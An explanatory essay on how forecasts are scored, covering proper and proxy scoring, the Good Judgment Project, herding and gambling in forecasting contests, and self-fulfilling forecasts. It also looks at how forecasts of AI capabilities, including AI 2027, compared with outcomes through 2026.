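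Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock's main result is the title of their 2025 paper in *Management Science*, *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*. In the earlier *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues score forecasts before the outcome is known by replacing it with an estimate that is available immediately, such as a good crowd's probability.

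Suppose the crowd gives an event a 70% chance, which is correct, and a forecaster gives it 60%. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than the crowd's. This difference is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known. A single real outcome is a much noisier measure. If the event happens, she does worse than the crowd by 0.07, and if it doesn't, she does better by 0.13. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, reports that scoring people against others' forecasts works almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes. But under this method, someone who knows better than the crowd will look like a poor forecaster until the outcome proves her right.

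Organizers can also test people before they forecast anything. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests of thinking ability for this purpose. According to the newsletter article, a similar test by Mark Himmelstein and others predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance. An abstract of the study, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, gives a figure of 75% for a one-hour test.

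Written explanations offer another early clue, and they can be read before a forecaster has a track record. In Karvetski and colleagues' study, the language model's grades were better at spotting forecasters who would do badly than at picking out the very best. The grades were also more closely related to accuracy than human ratings from the same tournament. The human raters tended to prefer longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

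## Does public scoring improve forecasts, and what does it distort?

Scoring can improve public forecasts in two ways. Forecasters who see their scores may take more care and learn from their mistakes, and readers may use the scores to decide whom to listen to. Scores can help readers choose even if no forecaster improves, as long as the people who were accurate last year tend to be accurate this year. The best-known evidence for scoring often doesn't separate these two effects.

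### Experts whom nobody had scored

In the 1980s Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, eventually gathering about 29,000 predictions from 284 people. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his book on the study, the project ran for almost 20 years because he had to wait for the outcomes. To give their odds, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Tetlock graded calibration and discrimination separately.

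*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than random guessing, and that simple methods such as extending the recent trend beat all of them. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse than the foxes and were more reluctant to admit mistakes.

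Tetlock's study of experts had no publicly scored group for comparison, so it can't show that scoring would have helped, though people often cite it as an argument for keeping score. It found that expertise does not guarantee accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study gave the experts little reason to do their best. There were no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity before professionals would take part. That demand for anonymity suggests that established experts expected a public record to hurt them more than it helped.

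### What the Good Judgment Project compared

Better evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won the tournament and also ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

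In the first year the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. A third of the groups got no training, a third learned to think through scenarios, and a third learned to reason about probability, for example by asking how often similar events had happened. The training took about 45 minutes. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see what others had forecast, and some worked in teams of up to 25. In the second year the project kept the most effective arrangements and put 60 of the first year's top scorers into five teams of "superforecasters".

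The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
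| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork lowered the error of untrained people by 18%. Trained teams had 28% less error than untrained individuals, and superforecasters had about a third less than trained teams. Volunteers chose their own questions, which can distort raw averages, but scores adjusted for this also favored training, teams and superforecasters. Training had a less consistent effect than teamwork. In the second year the effect of training was statistically clear only in the middle period, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones.

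Random assignment makes the figures for training and teamwork fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters' advantage is harder to interpret because the project chose them for their accuracy, then gave them talented teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues said in 2014 that they still wanted to find out how well ordinary forecasters would do if told they were special.

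### Feedback or selection?

A summary of a talk by Tetlock (2015), in *Superforecasting*, opens with the claim that keeping score is all it takes to improve forecasting. The project's experiments did not test this, because nobody forecast without feedback. Every volunteer could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard of the top 10% in their group. The experiments measured what training and teamwork added for people who could already see their scores.

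The evidence that scores help identify good forecasters is much stronger. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, so someone who scores one standard deviation better than average one year would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation better than average the next. About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept their status from year to year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if they had owed their places to luck alone.

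The superforecasters' steady accuracy may overstate how lasting their skill was, because working in elite teams could have offset any drop in accuracy as their earlier good luck faded. But even a smaller correlation between past and later accuracy would make past scores useful for choosing whose forecasts to read.

Past scores also help when many forecasts are combined. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training, and teamwork or prediction markets, and another 35% to statistical methods of combining forecasts. The project's best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%.

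One often-repeated claim, found in the summary of Tetlock's talk, is that the best amateurs did 30% better than intelligence officers with access to classified information. Kokotajlo quotes a similar margin, but for the whole project against a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited the result to superforecasters, and later to the project's best method of combining forecasts. The result shows how well many scored amateurs can do when their forecasts are combined with good statistics, but not that a typical superforecaster beats a typical analyst.

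The best evidence that feedback improves forecasts comes from weather forecasters. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities since the 1960s, and its forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained. Sangster and Manker, two members of its staff, wrote in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (1987) that verification was especially important because of the feedback it provides. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier research that found weather forecasters were well calibrated on rain, and report similar findings for expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. All three groups had made many similar judgments and received clear answers.

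A later check found modest errors. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) used almost 13 million rain forecasts, collected from three providers over two years. The Weather Service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20% in the cooler half of the year and 19% in the warmer half, and it rained about 22% of the time in both. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 17% and 16%. The service usually doesn't display a 10% chance of rain, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero, which would make its forecasts look drier than they were.

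This evidence isn't experimental either. Nobody has compared weather forecasters with a similar group that never learned whether it rained, and weather forecasters also have good computer models. A political forecaster who learns the outcomes of only a few dozen forecasts a year may improve much more slowly. Feedback probably helps, but the case for scoring doesn't depend on it, because we also need scores to identify the best forecasters.

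### Herding and exaggeration

Forecasters also care what clients and employers think of them, which can lead them away from an honest forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains how. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If she trusts the two sources equally, her honest forecast is 3%.

Her clients know the consensus is 2%, so if they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look a point off when the figure comes out. She would look better informed if clients thought her research had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she must publish 2.5%, halfway between the consensus and 3%, so her concern for her reputation moves her forecast toward the consensus.

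Clients who understand this will stop taking her number at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, her desire to look well informed then leaves them with less information, because she can credibly tell them only whether her research points above or below the consensus, not by how much.

A contest instead pushes forecasters away from the consensus. If the most accurate forecasters share a prize or a headline, each gains more when few others are right. Moving an honest forecast slightly further from the consensus hardly reduces the chance of being right, but noticeably reduces the number of people to share with. Forecasters therefore put too much weight on their own research and exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus.

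*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) tested which effect was stronger, using 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. It estimated that an honest forecaster would have given her own information a weight of 0.13 and the consensus the rest, whereas the actual weight on her own information was 0.27. If the consensus was 2% and her own information pointed to 4%, she would have published a forecast of about 2.5%, when her honest view was about 2.3%.

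That looks like exaggeration, but forecasters who were overconfident about their own research would produce the same pattern. Differences in their starting assumptions could also inflate the estimate. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in a survey that doesn't publish forecasters' names, where the incentive to show off should be weaker. This could count against their theory, but people in the industry told them that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for the public. Research on stock analysts is mixed too. Several studies find that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as one would expect of people who still have to earn a reputation.

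Herding can happen wherever an audience sees both the forecast and the outcome and judges the forecaster, which it will do whether or not anybody calculates a score. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster reports what she believes if clients reward her only for her own accuracy. A published proper score at least makes that kind of reward possible.

Exaggeration can help a reader who averages many forecasts, though not one who sees only a single forecast. Suppose growth will be 4%, the consensus is 2%, and many forecasters each give equal weight to the consensus and to their own research. Their research errors cancel out, but every forecast is pulled toward 2%, so the average is 3%. If they exaggerated by giving their own research a weight of three-quarters, the average would be 3.5%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a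 proof that simple averages can benefit in this way, but adds that better methods of combining forecasts work best with honest ones.

### A gamble on first place

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good score, but an entrant in a contest with one prize wants a better score than everyone else. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the chance is 80%, and her rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she beats him if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating therefore improves her chance of winning, even though it raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.18.

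Real entrants do this. Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball games. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. That was sensible for him, but anyone who wanted accurate basketball forecasts would have preferred his honest ones. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) raises the same problem for public forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Good Judgment Open.

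Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest in which the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner can always make honesty the single best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n entrants starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with her score:

> chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so higher is better. The entrant can't affect other entrants' scores, so she has the best chance of winning when she maximizes her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

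The example also shows the drawback, which is that the lottery is close to a coin toss. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

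The number of questions required is large, however, and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that it grows slightly faster than the number of entrants. Going from 100 to 1,000 entrants would require about 15 times as many questions, compared with 1.5 times as many in an ordinary contest with honest entrants. Organizers want the person with the best score to win, and the researchers know of no important contest that has used this lottery or a related design that adds random noise.

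Srinivasan and colleagues propose a contest with no lottery that scores each entrant against whichever combination of the other entrants' forecasts best fits the actual outcomes. Suppose an event really had a 5% chance, a skilled forecaster said 6%, and it happened. An ordinary contest would penalize her heavily for bad luck. If the best combination of the others' forecasts was 4%, the new contest would barely penalize her. On real forecasting data, this method predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. The mechanism is too complicated for them to prove directly that entrants do best by forecasting honestly, and their supporting theory assumes that the other entrants are honest.

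A simpler remedy is to drop the single prize and pay everyone according to their score. Organizers resist this because one big prize attracts attention and is cheaper to administer. Netflix's $1 million prize for the best prediction of its customers' film ratings probably caused much more excitement than small payments to everyone would have.

The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, but it rewarded high rank with the title of superforecaster and a free trip to a conference. Mellers and colleagues still found the volunteers remarkably well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident. The worst errors were in forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when people made them early in the period a question was open. Some of these forecasts may have been gambles, though Mellers and colleagues attribute the errors to people's failure to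 update. A prize for rank evidently doesn't have to ruin forecasts, at least when it goes to the top 2% instead of a single winner.

### Too much rain on The Weather Channel

A commercial forecaster may have a different reason to misstate the odds. People complain when they get soaked without warning but soon forget carrying an umbrella for nothing, so a company that wants to keep its audience might exaggerate the chance of rain.

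Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found a pattern that fits this suspicion. They recorded about 169,000 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website over 14 months, for 42 places across the United States. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time (about 270 of 4,930 forecasts). Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

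Bickel and Kim suggest another cause. The company's meteorologists edited the rain probability indirectly, by changing a verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then adjusted the numbers to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. Bickel and Kim didn't examine whether the company wanted to please its viewers.

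Later data also fit the umbrella theory badly. In the larger study by Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts still overstated the chance of precipitation, by 3.2 percentage points in the cooler months and 0.6 in the warmer ones. But its forecasts for three to seven days ahead understated it in both seasons. A company that overstated the chance of rain to avoid complaints would probably have done so in its longer-range forecasts too.

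Scoring didn't create this bias, whatever its cause, and nobody would have known how large it was without scoring. The company didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day. They hoped their results would help the company improve, but it isn't clear from the later figures that it did. Between the two studies, the next-day bias fell from 6.4 points to 0.6 in the warmer months but rose from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cooler ones. Daily feedback doesn't help forecasters much if they don't keep the records or can't change the software.

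### Forecasts that change the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model assumes that a forecast can't affect what it predicts, which is true of rain but not of elections, bank runs or traffic. If people react to a forecast, publishing it can change the outcome, so it might seem that no such forecast could be right.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that this doesn't follow. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of commuters who will take a certain bridge, and that some of them avoid the bridge when they expect it to be busy:

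> share who take the bridge = 80% − 0.6 × forecast

If nobody heard a forecast, 80% would take the bridge. If the service forecasts 80%, only 32% take it. If the service allows for the forecast's influence and forecasts 50%, the forecast comes true.

A correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast and both stay within fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, a correct forecast is a point on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve showing the outcome after people react to each forecast starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecaster can find that point only if she knows how people will react.

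In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues studied the same loop in machine learning and called it performative prediction. In a typical case, a bank forecasts that a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They proved that if forecasters keep correcting their forecasts to match the latest outcomes, the forecasts settle down, provided that outcomes don't respond too strongly to forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the bridge example, the successive forecasts are 80%, 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, which close in on 50%. If each extra point in the bridge forecast drove away more than one point of traffic, the errors would grow instead.

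They also distinguished a forecast that fits the outcomes it produces from one that has the smallest error once its own influence is counted. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a respected forecaster publishes a low probability of failure, but a 95% chance if she publishes a high one, because depositors flee. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be correct, and both would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.0475, even though publishing the second makes the bank far more likely to fail. We therefore can't tell from her calibration whether she foresaw a failure or caused it.

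The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty applies only if a forecaster's report can't affect the true chance of the event. If it can, she can also lower her penalty by pushing that chance towards 0% or 100%. This is a remote concern for most public forecasters, because few people act on what they say, but a serious one for a central bank or a rating agency.

### When a warning works

Warnings often pose a harder problem than the bridge example, because people's reactions to them can change abruptly. Suppose a town evacuates only if forecasters put the chance of deaths from a flood at 60% or more. The chance of deaths is 80% if people stay and 5% if they leave. No public forecast can be correct, because people stay if it is below 60%, making it too low, and leave if it is 60% or more, making it too high. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply, because the chance of deaths drops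 abruptly when the forecast reaches 60%.

| Forecast of deaths | What the town does | Actual chance of deaths | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stays | 80% | 0.72 |
| 59% | Stays | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | Evacuates | 5% | 0.61 |

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of flooding probably saves lives, but she gets three times the penalty of one who says 59% and leaves people in danger. A forecaster who cared only about her score would keep her forecast just below the level that triggers an evacuation. Judging flood warnings this way would be reckless, however carefully the organizers designed the score.

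A forecast of the river's height avoids this problem. If the town also needs to know the danger to people, the forecaster can publish two probabilities of harm, 80% if people stay and 5% if they leave. If the town evacuates, the judges score only the 5%. They can check the 80% on other occasions when a town stays put, though towns that ignore warnings may differ from those that heed them. Some warnings, such as one about a war that diplomats then prevent, leave nothing to compare, so a score can't settle whether they were right.

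### Who chooses the questions?

Tetlock's trade-off between rigor and relevance gets worse when reputations depend on scores, because forecasters and organizers then have a reason to prefer questions that are easy to settle. IARPA's tournament avoided the most trivial questions by taking its questions from the intelligence community, which had an interest in the answers. But Kokotajlo notes that the questions were generally about events between a month and a year away, and that the organizers chose ones to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. These limits exclude most rare disasters and nearly everything that will take decades.

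A minor event can decide a forecasting question on an important subject. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Someone who wanted to know whether rival navies were close to fighting would have learned little from the answer.

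Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, whose questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company takes its own topics from decision-makers and warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a "parlor game". It sells forecasts to those decision-makers, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice is sound because forecasters can't fill their records with easy questions if users choose them.

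The public may still be unable to check the answers to users' questions. In his 2015 talk, Tetlock gave a 70% chance that within ten years US National Intelligence Estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. That forecast is specific and its deadline has passed, but the government keeps most of these estimates secret, so outsiders can't count the probabilities.

Scores may also undervalue people who contribute something other than accuracy. Kokotajlo describes Tetlock's view that hedgehogs make poor forecasters but work out detailed theories and raise interesting questions, which better forecasters can then use. If scoring drove hedgehogs out of public debate, those better forecasters might eventually become less accurate, though nobody seems to have tested this. The risk is smaller if readers treat a score as evidence of how accurate someone's probabilities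 are and judge their ideas separately.

### Blame the score or the contest?

Most of these problems come from the way people reward forecasters. Paying forecasters for their own scores instead of for first place removes the incentive to gamble and much of the reason to exaggerate. Forecasters herd because their audience judges them informally, so abolishing scores would not stop herding and would make it harder to detect. The Weather Channel's wet bias is also a reason for more scoring.

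There are two objections to scoring itself. First, if a forecast can change its own outcome, the score may reward a forecaster for causing harm or penalize her for preventing it. Changing the formula doesn't fix this, so the organizer has to ask a different question or leave the forecast unscored. Second, scoring leaves out questions that nobody can settle, some of which matter a great deal. A forecaster's score therefore doesn't measure everything she contributes, but that is a weak reason to stop scoring the forecasts that can be settled, because unscored pundits are no better at answering the other questions.

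## How did AI forecasts do once their dates came?

People have forecast the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, mostly without anyone checking them afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions, including 95 timeline forecasts, which say when a major AI milestone will arrive. Armstrong reduced each timeline forecast to the year in which its author expected machines to think about as well as people, using the midpoint if the author gave a range.

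About a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed. Most of those were made before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, and they typically gave dates about as far ahead. A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it makes her work seem relevant but probably won't embarrass her during her career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another suspicion, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could test gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

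We can't tell from this history who was good at forecasting. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every forecast that it would arrive by then was wrong, however skilled the forecaster.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that the column used to pick out experts recorded how each author had reached the forecast. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by type of author. Of the forecasts from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27%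 of those from other AI researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original claim as evidence of forecasters' poor record.

Capability forecasts are easier to check. These are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will score on a test, by a given date, often only a year or two away. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2022, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with the outcomes.

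### Gold at 2.3%

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

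Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
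| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's probabilities together gives a chance of all four happening of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. This calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, which they weren't, since better language models help with all four.

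Across all 38 questions, though, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants could not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions suited both methods, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend method.

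The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year, superforecasters by a factor of 32 and experts by a factor of 60.

### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

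A later survey drew on a very different group, the readers and followers of AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked them to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 421 people answered. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

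The last column of the table below shows the change the median forecaster predicted as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% would be exactly right and a higher figure means the forecaster expected too much change. The starting values for the benchmarks include OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change foreseen |
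|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
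| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | About 900% |

On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified implied nearly twice as much progress as there was, though at 88% it was only seven points above the actual score of 81%. Epoch AI couldn't explain why the scores stayed so low, and warned against concluding much from this.

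The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting value based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the three companies' annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the December figure. The outdated starting value therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple. The survey also gave respondents an outdated figure for Cybench. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that they saw a best score of 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

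The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. This is mainly because respondents doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons.

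When people submitted their forecasts greatly affected how they ranked. The o3 announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and about two-thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered after it. The overall rank of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reflects when he answered more than it reflects his judgment. He came 41st out of 413 overall but eighth among the 138 who had answered before o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

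In AI Digest's earlier forecasting survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25, but most of the questions resolve at the end of the year.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which began in summer 2025 and included 339 experts. Most of the forecasts are for the end of 2026 or much later, but events have already made several of them outdated.

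In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, before the institute had published the forecasts.

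The experts' forecast was much too low, but the miss was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 meant about two, a difference of about three problems. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI systems had solved collectively.

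The panel also forecast the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

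*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of these forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who sits on the panel and was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

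These results are somewhat one-sided because a record score can only go up. A forecast for December that is too low may be proven wrong by May, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year is over. Early checks therefore find underestimates first. This doesn't excuse errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but the panel's final record will probably look more balanced than its early one.

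### What does "65% of the pace" mean?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over writing software in early 2027 and then improves itself far beyond human ability later that year. The story includes many dated numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with what happened and found that, overall, progress had been running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

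To get such a figure, the grader works out how fast each quantity moved in reality compared with the story. Roughly:

> pace = time the story took to reach a level / time it really took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at around $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. Scores in the story rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

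The same multiplier can be applied to the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI begins to take over coding in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the date further, to mid-2028.

The overall figure depends heavily on how the grader averages. Seven of the project's 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If all seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, in four categories, had a pace of 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 60%. In the actual grading, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At a pace of 84%, the takeover of coding would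 begin in May 2027 instead of December.

The scores also depend on what progress is measured against. The project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the story had said, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how large the speedup already was in early 2025. That lower starting point makes progress look slow even if the speedup has since grown as fast as predicted. Progress on METR's measure of coding ability was at 104% of the pace implied by the project's own model, but 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the story, which contained an error that made the predicted path too fast.

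By August 2026 the overall figure had risen to between 70% and 90%, which Todd cites as a sign that *AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts. The rise doesn't show that AI sped up by that much, because the project had removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been very slow, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. The earlier results for single predictions, 75% and 84%, were also already within the new range.

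The project graded its own forecasts in both rounds. There is little sign that it graded them generously, since it published the individual results and its preferred average in the first round made the story look less accurate. But someone who writes a story, chooses which parts to grade and decides how to average them can bias the result without meaning to. The story also doesn't attach probabilities to its numbers, so a pace multiplier isn't a score in the usual sense, and readers can't tell whether a pace of 65% was well within the range the forecasters thought likely.

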